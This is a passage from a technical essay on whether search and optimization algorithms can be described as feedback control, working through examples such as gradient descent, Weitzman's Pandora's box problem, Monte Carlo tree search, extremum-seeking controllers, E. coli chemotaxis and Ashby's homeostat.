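xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

With a step of 0.001 and β = 0.9, the error in the estimate of the square root of 2 oscillates as it shrinks, and the size of the oscillation halves about every 13 steps instead of every 43. In 2017, Bin Hu and Lessard described such methods as combinations of standard parts from control engineering. Gradient descent is an integrator, and the heavy-ball method smooths the gradient with a filter that engineers call a lag compensator before integrating it.

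For plain gradient descent, the control vocabulary adds little, because numerical analysts have their own derivation of the step-size limit, 2 divided by the curvature, which gives the same 0.125. The control form is more useful when the function isn't known exactly. Control engineers have long dealt with loops in which one part is linear and fully known and another, such as a valve that sticks somewhat, is known only within bounds. The gradient can be treated as the second part if, for example, the function's curvature is known to lie between 1 and 25. The engineers' methods can then be used to prove that an algorithm converges for every function within those bounds.

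Lessard, Recht and Packard also used a case of this kind to show how the heavy-ball method can fail. For quadratic functions with curvature between 1 and 25, its best settings are α = 1/9 and β = 4/9, which reduce the error by about a third per step. Now take a function whose slope is 25x below x = 1, x + 24 between 1 and 2, and 25x − 24 above 2. It has a single minimum, at 0, and its curvature stays within that range. But when started at 3.3, the method settles into a cycle of roughly 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12, although anyone who had tested it only on quadratics would have expected it to converge. The loop description is informative in the sense defined earlier, because the same analysis applies to functions that nobody used in constructing it.

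### Running the iterations on a power grid

In these examples the loop exists only inside a computer. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) surveys a branch of engineering that connects an optimization algorithm to a physical plant. The algorithm sends its current estimate to the plant as an input, then uses the plant's measured response to compute its next step.

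Suppose a plant's output settles at y = u + d, where u is the input and d is an unmeasured disturbance, and the aim is to minimize (y² − 2)². An engineer who assumes that d is zero can solve the problem on a computer and set u to 1.414. If d is in fact 0.3, the output is 1.714 and (y² − 2)² is about 0.88 instead of 0. Hauswirth and colleagues call this open-loop approach feedforward. In the feedback version, the controller measures y, computes the gradient at the measured value, and adjusts u until the gradient is zero, without estimating d. It stops at u = 1.114, where the output is 1.414.

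The general law they give is

u' = −ε ∇h(u)ᵀ ∇Φ(y)ᵀ,

where Φ is the cost, ε is the gain, and ∇h(u) describes how much the settled output changes when the input changes. The controller needs this sensitivity but no other model of the plant. (Some controllers learn it by probing the plant.) If the sensitivity has the wrong sign, the controller climbs the cost function instead of descending it, and makes the same mistake as the thermostat with the reversed furnace.

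The physical plant also adds a problem that the computer program doesn't have, which is that it takes time to respond. Hauswirth and colleagues illustrate this with the cost (y² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1, and a plant that behaves like a weight on a lightly damped spring:

y'' + 2y' + 25(y − u) = 0.

At rest, the output equals the input. If the plant responded instantly, any positive gain would take the output downhill to a minimum. Because the plant takes time to respond, the controller acts on a gradient that reflects earlier inputs. In the paper's simulations, runs from the same starting point end at one minimum or the other, or diverge, depending on the gain. A standard stability calculation near either minimum gives the condition ε < 0.25. Above that, the controller can't hold the output at a minimum even if the output starts very close to one.

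Power grids are their main application. A grid operator wants to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading any line or letting voltages leave their permitted range. Operators routinely solve such problems numerically, but the equations that relate voltages to power flows are nonlinear, which makes the computation demanding. In a feedback scheme, the controller applies its settings to the grid and measures the resulting currents and voltages. By physical law, these satisfy the power-flow equations whatever the settings, so the controller doesn't have to solve those equations itself.

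In a simplified example, a feedback loop finds the cheapest way to split demand between two generators. Producing one more megawatt costs p₁ at the first generator and 2p₂ at the second, where p₁ and p₂ are their outputs in megawatts. The controller broadcasts a price, and each generator raises its output until another megawatt would cost more than the price. If the generators produce too little, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and the controller keeps raising the price while the frequency is low. With a demand of 90 megawatts, the price settles at 60, and the generators produce 60 and 30 megawatts. This division is the cheapest because at any other, one generator could take over some of the other's production at a lower cost. If demand rises to 120, the outputs move to 80 and 40. The controller reaches these divisions without measuring demand or comparing one division with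 another.

A gradient search literally becomes a feedback loop when it runs on a power grid, and its equations can stay the same. The intermediate values, which are only candidate solutions when the search runs in a computer, become actions that affect the people using the electricity.

Hauswirth and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the feedback and feedforward approaches is not always sharp. Model predictive control, which includes the Neurothermostat, combines feedback with planning. Some of the feedback schemes they review solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find a permissible direction to move in. The steps taken to solve these smaller problems are still not actions on the plant.

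### When no result steers the next candidate

Suppose a prize lies behind one of 1,000 doors, and every door is equally likely. Someone who opens them in order finds the prize after 500.5 doors on average. No other order does better, because opening a wrong door rules out only that door. Opening doors at random, without keeping track of which have been opened, raises the average to 1,000.

Now suppose each empty room contains a note indicating whether the prize is behind a higher or lower number. If the searcher starts in the middle and halves the range each time, they need to open at most ten doors, because ten are enough for any range of up to 1,023. This is a feedback process because the searcher measures a direction and uses it to narrow the range, which determines which note comes next. In a more elaborate search, the searcher could also plan which door to open to learn the most.

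Unlike the square-root program, however, this search doesn't recover from interference. Suppose the prize is behind door 737, and the searcher has opened door 500 and narrowed the range to doors 501 through 1,000. If someone changes the lower end of the recorded range to 801, every later note will read "lower", and the search will run out of doors without finding the prize. The search fails because it relies on a record of old answers and can't detect that the record is wrong, whereas the square-root program needs only the gradient at its current estimate. Steering by results and recovering from a disturbance are therefore separate properties, even though the square-root program has both.

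When the rooms contain no notes, the searcher doesn't steer at all. Unless room 213 contains the prize, the searcher opens door 214 next. Even if the room's contents count as a measurement and stopping counts as an action, the only correction this loop can make is to end the process. It therefore lacks the third thing a mechanistic reduction requires, which is an effect on what the loop measures next.

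Even that correction is missing when the searcher can't recognise the best candidate on sight. If three routes take 34, 29 and 41 minutes, a planner that evaluates complete routes one by one has to check all three before it knows that the 29-minute route is the quickest. It stores the best route so far and replaces it whenever a later one is quicker. The stored route depends on the scores but doesn't affect which route the planner evaluates next. If someone overwrites it with the 34-minute route just after the planner has evaluated the second one, the third doesn't beat it, and the planner returns the 34-minute route because nothing makes it re-evaluate the 29-minute one.

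Blind enumeration can still be described as a system whose state, a counter and the best candidate found so far, changes over time until it reaches its final value. This is a redescription in the weakest sense, because it applies just as well to a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

### The algebraic solver

A reader of Flint's essay raised a different objection, that the definition requires time. A computer can minimise a convex function, one shaped like a single bowl, by differentiating it and solving for the point where the slope is zero. The program certainly seems to optimise, though it never produces a series of improving estimates.

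Flint found the case fascinating but asked why it was an objection. He wondered whether the complaint was only that nobody could tell from a single moment whether optimisation was happening. The reader replied that the usual statement of an optimisation problem, to find the x for which f(x) is greatest, doesn't mention time, so it would be very surprising if a definition of optimisation needed to. The reader also gave the example of a system that tests many choices in parallel and then selects the best. Someone else suggested calling something that finds the highest value a *maximizer* and something that improves a state step by step an *optimizer*.

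In another discussion, someone tried to defend the definition by treating the computer's initial state as the starting point, since doing the algebra is still a physical process that takes time. The reply was that the definition requires the target configurations to be among the starting configurations, and a computer about to begin the algebra may not be in a target state.

That reply depends on how one chooses to describe the starting states. Changing a value in the debugger while the solver runs is a plainer test. For the function (x² − 2)², the solver sets the slope 4x³ − 8x to zero and gets three solutions: 0, √2 and −√2. If someone changes the 8 to a 9 before the solver finishes, it gets 0, 1.5 and −1.5 instead. The solver takes time to run, but it has no feedback about its errors, so no later step moves 1.5 back towards 1.414.

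How much this damages the reduction depends on the function. A convex function with one solution leaves the solver with a single candidate, so by the definition used here the solver isn't searching. That case is a counterexample to the claim that all optimisation is feedback control, but not to the claim that all search is. For (x² − 2)², the solver still has to reject 0, which is a peak. One way is to score all three solutions, which gives 4 for x = 0 and 0 for the other two, and keep one with the lowest score. The solver is then selecting, though from only three candidates, and none of the scores affects which solution comes next. The system that tests its choices in parallel is an even clearer case, because it has every candidate before it computes the first score.

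### Keeping partial success

Between blind enumeration and a search with a gradient, there are many processes that get some help from their results but no direction. W. Ross Ashby, who later proved the good regulator theorem with Conant, gave an example in his book *Design for a Brain*. A system has 1,000 parts, and each has a probability of one half of coming out right on any trial. How long it takes to get them all right depends on what happens to the parts that succeed early:

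| Procedure | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| Try all the parts at once, and start again unless all succeed | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits |
| Try one part until it succeeds, then move on to the next | 2,000 |
| Try all the parts at once, keep those that succeed and retry the rest | about 11 |

In the last procedure, about 500 parts are still wrong after one round, 250 after two and one after ten. The number of wrong parts halves every round, just as the error in the square root of 2 halves every 43 steps. But a trial never shows which way to change a part, so each one is as blind as opening a door. The improvement comes entirely from knowing which parts are already right and leaving them alone.

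This is enough to make it a feedback process, because the system measures which parts are wrong and acts on those, which changes what it measures in the next round. If someone knocks a finished part out of place, the process corrects it, provided it rechecks finished parts. The version that handles one part at a time without rechecking would miss the change.

Whether a search can use this kind of feedback depends mostly on the problem. A combination lock stays shut whether one wheel is wrong or all of them are, so a thief who can't feel the wheels move has no partial success to keep. Ashby's figures also hold only if the parts are independent. If adjusting the fortieth part can spoil the first thirty-nine, keeping those may help very little. The claim that every search steers towards good candidates therefore assumes that a failed candidate still gives the searcher some information about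 where to look or what to keep.

### What gets lost

Even when the translation into feedback works, it obscures a search's ability to go straight to any candidate, since a feedback loop has to continue from wherever it is. Adding x to the function in the square-root program gives (x² − 2)² + x, which has a minimum of about 1.38 near x = 1.35 and a lower one of about −1.44 near x = −1.47. Gradient descent from 1 settles at 1.35 without detecting the better solution. A search that evaluates every tenth from −3 to 3 tests 61 candidates and returns −1.5, which is close to the lower minimum, because it doesn't have to cross the hump between the two minima.

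Rewriting a search as a feedback loop also makes bad candidates look more dangerous than they are. In the square-root program, an estimate of 3 does no harm. An algorithm that tries a terrible setting and then returns to a good one can work very well as a search, but it can be disastrous as a controller. For power grids, Hauswirth and colleagues distinguish limits that the grid can exceed for a while, such as the heating of a line, from limits that would cause immediate collapse if the controller crossed them even once.

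Finally, a search produces an answer that people can use apart from the process that found it. Once the square-root program has printed 1.414, someone can switch off the computer and use the number elsewhere. A second driver can also use the route planner's list. Unlike these answers, the warmth a thermostat produces lasts only as long as the thermostat keeps working or the walls hold the heat. But because the printed answer is separate from the program, the program doesn't correct it after finishing, so if someone changes the 1.414 to 3, it stays at 3.

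## Choosing what to examine next as a control problem

When a prize is equally likely to be behind any of 1,000 doors, opening one door doesn't help the searcher choose the next. But if some doors take a minute to open and others an hour, or some are more likely than others to hide the prize, the searcher has to decide which door to try first and when to give up, even though what is behind one door is still no guide to what is behind another.

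In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues from decisions like these that a search contains a controller. A powerful search algorithm is good at choosing what to evaluate next, given the current state of the search. Each evaluation uses processing time that the algorithm can't get back, so it has only one attempt at its target of finding a good candidate quickly. It can return to an old candidate at any point, but it uses up time along a single course of events, as a missile uses up fuel. This argument applies beyond the square-root program because it doesn't need a gradient.

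### Boxes that cost money to open

Economists have an exact version of this problem. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows the fee for opening each box and the probabilities of the prizes it might hold, and the prizes are independent. She can open the boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the best prize she has found. She wants the highest average prize after fees.

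The solution gives each box a reservation value z, defined by

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)].

Here X is the prize in the box and E stands for the average. If Pandora already has a prize worth z, opening the box improves on it by an average of exactly the fee. Suppose box A costs 1 to open and holds 10 with probability 0.5, and is otherwise empty. If she already has 8, she would gain 2 half the time, an average of 1, so z is 8. Box B also costs 1, but holds 20 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty. If she already has 10, she would gain 10 a tenth of the time, which also averages 1, so z is 10.

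Weitzman proved that Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop when her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. She should therefore start with B, although its average prize is only 2 and A's is 5:

B first: −1 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.6

A first: −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.1 × 20) = 4.5

The only reason to open a box now instead of later is that its prize might be good enough to end the search. Prizes below the reservation value therefore don't affect the order. If A held 6 whenever it didn't hold 10, its average prize would rise to 8, but its reservation value would still be 8. Opening B first would still give the higher expected net payoff, 7.3 compared with 7.2.

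In 2016 Robert Kleinberg and colleagues found a short way to check such results. Their method caps each prize at its box's reservation value and treats opening boxes as free. Box A then yields 8 half the time and box B yields 10 a tenth of the time, so the larger prize averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.6. They proved that no policy in the original problem can beat this average, and that Pandora's rule achieves it.

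The search now has a state, which is the set of closed boxes and the best prize so far. Its control law turns that state into an action. With 20 boxes, working out the best action separately for every state would mean covering over a million possible sets of closed boxes. Pandora's rule needs only 20 reservation values, each calculated from one box alone.

But the rule makes little use of feedback. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) points out that Pandora can fix the whole order before she opens anything, like the searcher who opens the doors in numerical order. What she finds affects only when she stops. Demski's argument shows that choosing what to examine is a control problem, but solving it may not require feedback control, because the best solution may be a list written in advance.

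### When a find should change the order

If the prizes are related, the order in which Pandora opens the boxes depends on what she finds. Suppose a prize of 20 is equally likely to be in box D or box E, and each costs 4 to open. A third box, C, costs 1 and holds a prize of 2 if the 20 is in D, or 1 if it is in E. If Pandora opens D and then, when necessary, E, she makes 20 − 4 − 2 = 14 on average. If she opens C first, she learns which box holds the 20 and makes 20 − 1 − 4 = 15. Taken alone, C has a reservation value of only 0.5, compared with 12 for D and for E, so Pandora's rule would wrongly put it last. Here the search is a feedback process in the full sense, because what she finds in C determines which box she opens next.

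This kind of steering can be very hard to learn from data. Beyhaghi and Cai report a result by Shuchi Chawla and colleagues for boxes whose contents may be related in any way, where the searcher learns about the relationships from past samples. Even roughly matching the best adaptive order can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of boxes, so Chawla and colleagues aimed to do nearly as well as the best fixed order.

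Even with independent boxes, a small change in the rules can make the choice hard. Suppose Pandora may also take a box home unopened, without paying the fee. With A and B, she should open B and, if it is empty, take A unopened, which gives her −1 + 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 on average. With many boxes, finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A searcher might therefore spend more time finding the best order than following it would save.

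### Keeping the best find

Weitzman notes that Pandora pays her fees during the search but collects her prize after it, and that she can go back to an earlier box at no charge. He illustrates why this matters with a company that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save the company 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save it 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Ignoring development time, the best plan starts with omega and makes 78 on average.

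Suppose the company has to start with alpha. It should then develop omega, whatever alpha turns out to save, because it can fall back on alpha if omega fails. This earns 75 on average. If it had to use alpha at once or abandon it forever, its best choice would be to stop after alpha, which earns 62.5 on average. Being able to go back is therefore worth 12.5 to the company. A missile that has flown past its target can't fall back on an earlier position. Pandora can't undo her spending, just as a controller can't undo its actions, but she can keep what she finds, as a selection process does.

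### The value of a computation

Each evaluation a computer program makes takes time. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision, minus the loss caused by the delay. Suppose a route planner knows that one route takes 30 minutes and estimates that another takes either 25 or 41, with equal probability. Without more information, it should recommend the first. If it looks up the traffic on the second, it has a 50% chance of finding a five-minute saving, and otherwise it keeps its original choice. The lookup is therefore worth 2.5 minutes, minus the time it takes. If the second route took either 31 or 35 minutes, the lookup would be worthless, because neither result would change the recommendation.

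Russell and Wefald made the problem manageable by treating each computation as if it were the last one before the decision. This can end a search too soon. Suppose the second route has two halves, each of which takes 14 or 20 minutes with equal probability. If the planner looks up one half and finds it quick, it still expects the whole route to take 31 minutes, so a single lookup appears to have no value. But a quarter of the time both halves are quick and the route takes 28 minutes. Looking up both halves therefore saves 30 seconds on average, more than the ten seconds the two lookups take. To find this saving, the planner has to plan its search more than one step ahead.

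Bayesian optimisation applies similar reasoning when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, such as a laboratory test that lasts a day. A program fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model gives a prediction and a margin of error for every untested setting. A common rule is to test the setting with the highest expected improvement, E[max(X − best so far, 0)], where X is the setting's uncertain result. This is the right-hand side of Weitzman's equation, with the best result in place of z. Suppose the best result so far is 10. One setting has a prediction of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a prediction of 8 with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvements are about 0.04 and 0.45, so the program tests the setting with the worse prediction, just as Pandora opens B.

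Each test also changes the predictions for similar settings, so the program's next choice depends on its earlier results even when it plans only one test ahead. Some researchers treat the whole series of tests as one sequential decision problem, in which an early test can be worthwhile because it makes later ones more useful.

### Steering a tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, chooses a move by simulating possible continuations. Each simulation follows a line of moves to a new position and evaluates it. The program then uses that value to update the averages for all the moves along the line. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, give the selection rule of a widely used version called UCT. In position s, the next simulation tries the move a with the highest value of

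Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result of the move so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N(s) is the number of visits to the position. The constant c determines how much the rule favours rarely tried moves. Suppose c is 1, one move has averaged 0.6 over 80 simulations, and another has averaged 0.5 over 20. Their scores are about 0.84 and 0.98, so the program tries the second move. If that move keeps averaging 0.5, the scores are roughly equal after about 20 more simulations, and the program soon returns to the first move.

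This is feedback in the strict sense, because the results change the averages, the averages determine which line the program simulates next, and that simulation produces the next result. But the rule comes from bandit problems, in which the reward from every trial counts. In 2012, Nicholas Hay, Russell and colleagues argued that a bandit problem is the wrong model for a search, because a simulated defeat uses up only time and the program plays only the move it finally chooses. In the experiments, which included Go, rules that selected simulations for their effect on that final choice did better than bandit rules. A program that treats its search too much like ordinary control therefore wastes simulations by avoiding bad results that do no harm.

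### Whether planning a search repays its cost

In the replies to *Selection vs Control*, one reader doubted that planning would ever help a search much. The reader argued that deep learning's optimisation algorithms are simple, since students learn gradient descent in second-year calculus and its common variants take less than a page of code. The reader also asked how long-term planning could help anyone search for a good network architecture, since that isn't a system with a state.

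Demski answered that it helps in the same way as planning a series of experiments, because the question that yields the most information now may not yield the most in the long run. But he conceded that the overhead usually seems to outweigh the savings, and that "dumber" methods have proved easier to scale up.

The objection about state rests on confusing the candidates with the search. Testing an architecture leaves it unchanged but adds to what the searcher knows, and Weitzman's state is a record of that knowledge. The objection about planning time is better, but its force depends on how long an evaluation takes. Suppose planning takes one second per candidate and reduces the number of candidates the search needs from 1,000 to 100. If each evaluation takes a millisecond, the search takes one second without planning and about 100 seconds with it. If each evaluation takes an hour, 100 seconds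 of planning saves 900 hours of evaluation. Planning saves time overall when an evaluation takes longer than about a ninth of a second.

Computation done during training can reduce the computation needed later for planning. Guez and colleagues built a neural network that carries out a tree search using learned rules instead of hand-written ones, including the rule for choosing simulations. With 25 simulations per move, it solved 84% of Sokoban levels. An ordinary tree search solved about 30% with the same number and needed 20 times as many simulations to match the network's result. The network's rule for choosing simulations was rewarded during training whenever a simulation improved the prediction of the right move, so the designers explicitly treated the search as a control problem.

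Better choice of simulations explains only part of this gain. A version that chose its simulations at random already did reasonably well, because training had also improved how the network stores and combines results. Training also required 250,000 levels played by an ordinary tree search using about 2,000 simulations per move. Results improved when the reward gave less weight to a simulation's later effects, because it is hard to trace a late improvement back to one early simulation. These findings fit Demski's concession that planning a search has real benefits but is often not worth the trouble.

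Reinforcement learning researchers use the term *search control* for deciding which situations to query a model about. *Meta-Gradient Search Control* (Burega, Martin and colleagues, 2024) studied a program in a T-shaped maze where the reward switches between the two arms every 600 episodes. The program learns from real moves and from moves simulated by a model. If it spreads its simulations evenly, it wastes many of them on the stem of the T, where the best move never changes, and on the ends of the arms, where the model is wrong about the reward. When a learned rule concentrated the simulations on the crossbar, the program earned more reward than it did with evenly spread simulations.

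After each real move, the rule that Burega and colleagues use slightly adjusts the probability of selecting each situation to simulate, to bring the outcome of simulated learning closer to the outcome after one more update from real experience. This makes it a feedback loop around a planner rather than a search for the best situations. The loop mostly affects speed, because the standard method of computing values still converges in a finite problem under the usual conditions if every situation has some chance of being selected.

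### Deriving algorithms from a control problem

In *On the Mathematics of the Natural Physics of Optimization*, Ross (2026) derives search algorithms from an optimal control problem. The state includes the current estimate and the gradient there, and the control is the direction the estimate moves. The target is any state that meets the standard conditions for an optimum, such as a gradient of zero. The designer chooses a quantity S that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and a limit on the size of a move. At each step, the algorithm selects the permitted direction that reduces S fastest, then the distance to move.

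For a function of several variables without constraints, let g be the gradient and H the matrix of curvatures. Take S = ½gᵀg, and limit the move u by requiring uᵀWu to stay below some bound, where W is a positive definite matrix that determines how the problem measures the size of a move. The best direction is then a positive multiple of

−W⁻¹Hg.

If W = H², this becomes −H⁻¹g, the direction of Newton's method. If W = H and H is positive definite, it becomes −g, the direction of gradient descent. If W = H but S is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes, the result is a method that uses only the signs of the slopes. Engineers had already invented this method to reduce communication between computers. For problems with constraints, the same approach gives sequential quadratic programming, a standard method for such problems.

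These derivations have some of the freedom of inverse optimal control, because the designer can choose S and W to suit the algorithm. For example, the choice that produces Newton's method uses the same curvatures as the method itself. But some of the framework's results don't depend on such choices. It shows that a method by Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa fails on linear problems, which other researchers had already proved by conventional means. The method adjusts the estimate x and a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. If the task is to minimise x subject to x = 1, its equations are x' = −(1 + λ) and λ' = x − 1, and the pair (x, λ) keeps circling the solution (1, −1) without getting closer.

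The theory assumes smooth functions of continuous variables, so it doesn't cover a choice between roads or chess moves. Its target also includes points that satisfy the necessary conditions for an optimum without being optimal. For example, when Newton's method starts from 0.5 on the function (x² − 2)², it converges to the peak at 0 instead of either minimum. Like Pandora's fixed order, the search can solve a control problem without being a feedback controller. Ross doesn't require the control to resist disturbances, and notes that an open-loop control would work in principle.

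### Where the searching has to stop

At each step, Ross's algorithm solves two smaller minimisation problems, one for the direction and one for the distance. Bayesian optimisation searches the settings for the one with the highest expected improvement. Even Pandora's rule and the UCT formula pick the largest number from a list, which is a small search by the definition used here. Demski mentions the general possibility that a search-controller models the space of candidates and uses its own search to plan what to try next. The controller inside the search would then contain another search, which might contain another controller.

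Any search that finishes includes at least one choice of candidate that the program makes without searching. If every search used another search to choose each of its candidates, no search could examine its first candidate until another had finished, and that one would have to wait for a third, so the program would never examine anything. An endless series of searches could finish only if they became shorter without limit, but every computer has a shortest step.

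In practice the series is short, because each level has to save more time than it takes. It is worth spending several minutes choosing a laboratory test that takes a day to run. Calculating one expected improvement takes a fraction of a second, so planning the order of these calculations is rarely worthwhile.

The regress proves that a search must eventually rely on steps that aren't searches, but it doesn't prove that those steps are feedback control. To find the largest of 20 reservation values, a computer can read through the list in order, like the planner that evaluates complete routes one by one. Simulated annealing proposes its changes at random. A Bayesian optimisation program may start from several random settings and follow the gradient of expected improvement uphill from each, which makes its lowest-level steps partly chance and partly feedback.

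Broadening "control" to include fixed orders and random draws would save the stronger claim only by relabeling them, because any sequence of steps would then count as control. A fixed order would be open-loop control, like a heater on a timer, and a random draw would be a control law that ignores its measurements.

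## Classifying systems that fit both descriptions

Some systems fit both descriptions without any relabelling. The bacterium *E. coli* wanders through water until it reaches food, which sounds like a search, but the chemistry it senses food with corrects its own errors, much as a thermostat does. Asking which of the two it really is leads to a dispute about words. Five narrower questions are easier to check:

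1. Does the system try or represent alternatives?
2. Does it try them in a model or in the world?
3. Does trying one commit the system, or change its later options?
4. Does each result steer the next step?
5. Is there an output separate from the process?

The first two rows of the table below show clear and mostly opposite answers for the route planner and the thermostat. The fourth question doesn't separate them, because only some searches use each result to choose the next candidate, but it does show whether a search contains feedback.

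In a hard case, some answers to the five questions match the planner and others match the thermostat. The system may mix features of both. Or the two descriptions may concern different parts or timescales, so that each is correct at its own level. An answer may also depend on where the boundary is drawn, for instance on whether a dog breeder counts as part of the process that changes the dogs. To tell these cases apart, one can fix the part, the timescale and the boundary, then ask the five questions again. If the answers still conflict, the system does mix features of both.

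The table applies the questions to six hard cases. Three are *E. coli*, natural selection and the bottle cap. The others are the extremum-seeking controller, which wobbles its own input to find which way to move it; the homeostat, a machine that draws new settings at random when it becomes unstable; and the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among gambles with unknown odds.

| System | Alternatives? | Model or world? | Does a trial commit it or change later options? | Does each result steer the next step? | Separate output? | Source of the conflict |
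|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | Model | No | Depends on the algorithm | Yes | No conflict |
| Thermostat | No | – | No trials, but every action changes the room | Yes | No | No conflict |
| Extremum seeking | Yes | World | Slightly, if the plant is slow | Yes | Partly, a stored estimate | System |
| *E. coli*, swimming | Yes | World | Yes | Only the timing | No | Level |
| *E. coli*, adapting its sensors | No | – | No trials | Yes | No | Level |
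| Homeostat, fast loop | No | – | No trials, but every action moves the magnets | Yes | No | Level |
| Homeostat, random switching | Yes | World | Yes | Only whether to draw again | Partly, the setting it keeps | Level |
| Bandit | Yes | World | No, but it uses up a turn | Yes, under any sensible strategy | No | System |
| Natural selection | Yes | World | Yes | Yes, through descent | Only if someone takes one | Mostly boundary |
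| Bottle cap | No | – | No trials | Only if a reaction force counts as a step | No | Level |

### Extremum seeking

In 1922 the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed a way to tune the electricity supply of railways automatically, without a mathematical model of the supply. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, compares the method to a cook who adds a little salt, tastes the soup and adjusts. The controller adds a small wobble to its input and measures whether performance rises or falls with the wobble.

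Suppose the cost is (u − 3)², but the controller can only measure the cost and has no formula for it. It stores an estimate û of the best input, applies u = û + a sin(ωt), and updates the estimate by

û' = −k sin(ωt) · (û − 3 + a sin(ωt))².

The bracket squared is just the measured cost. If one expands it and averages over a cycle, the terms in sin and sin³ vanish and sin² averages to one half, which leaves

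average û' = −ka(û − 3).

With an estimate of 0, a wobble of amplitude 0.1 and a gain of 1, the estimate starts drifting towards 3 at 0.3 per unit of time, and the remaining distance halves about every seven units. *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control* (2018) describes the classical loop, which also filters the measured cost before multiplying it by the wobble and then smooths the product.

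Unlike a thermostat, the controller compares alternatives. At the start, the wobble raises the input to 0.1, where the cost is 8.41, and lowers it to −0.1, where the cost is 9.61. Multiplying by sin(ωt) gives these two costs opposite signs, so the estimate moves towards the input with the lower cost. But the controller tries its alternatives on the running plant, so the worse inputs affect anyone who depends on the plant. If the plant responds slowly, earlier inputs also affect later measurements, so the estimate has to change slowly.

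This conflict comes from the system, because one signal both tests the plant and operates it. Averaging can hide the conflict. Oliveira recounts that Miroslav Krstić and Hsin-Hsiung Wang proved in 2000 that such a loop behaves on average like a gradient method. But the averaged equation above leaves out the trials of different inputs, which are the controller's only way to find the slope.

The fifth question has a mixed answer. An engineer could read off û = 3 and switch the controller off, as if a search had finished. If the controller stays on, the input keeps swinging between 2.9 and 3.1, with an average loss of 0.005. *Exponential and Prescribed-Time Extremum Seeking with Unbiased Convergence* (2024) lets the wobble fade and amplifies its measured effect to compensate, so the estimate can settle exactly on the optimum. The wobble must not fade faster than the estimate improves. Once the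 wobble is too small to measure, though, the controller may miss a later move of the optimum from 3 to 4.

The boundary matters when two such controllers interact. Oliveira describes two firms that sell the same product, each making small changes to its price to find the most profitable one. Suppose a unit costs either firm 30 to make, and customers prefer the first firm's product but all leave if it costs 30 more than the other. If the second firm charges 44, the first earns most by charging 52. If the second cuts its price to 40, the first firm's best price falls to 50. Each firm alone is searching for its best price, which shifts as the other firm's price changes. Together they form a feedback system that settles near 50 and 40, where neither gains by changing its own price.

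### E. coli

*E. coli* moves towards food by a biased random search. It swims in a fairly straight line, tumbles for a moment, and sets off in a new random direction, but it tumbles less often when food is becoming more concentrated. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average towards food and 1 second away from it. An average run in each direction carries it 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back, so it advances 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds.

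The feedback description concerns the cell's sensors. If the concentration of an attractant rises and then stays constant, the cell first tumbles less, then returns to its usual rate. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) attributes this return to integral feedback, which engineers use to remove persistent errors. According to *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025), the cell adds up the difference between its current and set tendencies to tumble over time, and stores the total as methyl groups on its receptors.

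A simplified model shows how the two descriptions fit together. Let s be the signal from the food, m the stored total, and y the tendency to tumble, with set value y₀:

y = m − s, m' = k(y₀ − y).

If s jumps by 2 and stays there, y falls by 2 and then climbs back to y₀ as m rises by 2. If s instead keeps rising at a steady rate r, y settles at y₀ − r/k. The tendency to tumble then depends on how fast the signal is rising, not on its level. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* likewise describes integral feedback as a differentiator combined with a filter that smooths out fast noise. So the control loop in the sensors measures improvement, and the swimming depends on that measurement.

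It also keeps that measurement useful across five orders of magnitude of concentration, according to the lecture *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis*. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that the cell responds to proportional changes, so a rise from 100 to 110 units has about the same effect as a rise from 1 to 1.1.

The two descriptions apply to different levels of the same bacterium. Its sensors correct an error without trying anything, while the swimming cell tries directions. The swimming is only partly a search in the sense used here, because it generates and evaluates directions but doesn't return one. The cell has to swim in a direction to try it. This changes where the cell is and affects what it senses next, an effect that Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) emphasise in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. A bad result makes the cell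 turn sooner but doesn't indicate which way to turn.

*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* cautions that living cells may return exactly to their resting state extremely rarely, and that returning close to it may be good enough. If the store of methyl groups leaked slightly, the model would leave a small standing error, like the cruise control that runs a little below its setting. The answers to the five questions would stay the same, because the loop would still correct errors without trying alternatives.

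### The homeostat

Ashby built his homeostat in 1948 from four Royal Air Force bomb control units. Each unit carries a magnet that can swing either way from its central position, and its swing sends currents that push on the other magnets. While the magnets stay near the centre, the machine is an ordinary feedback regulator. When a magnet swings too far, a switch changes how its unit responds to the currents. Each of the four switches has 25 random settings, so the machine has 390,625 possible combinations.

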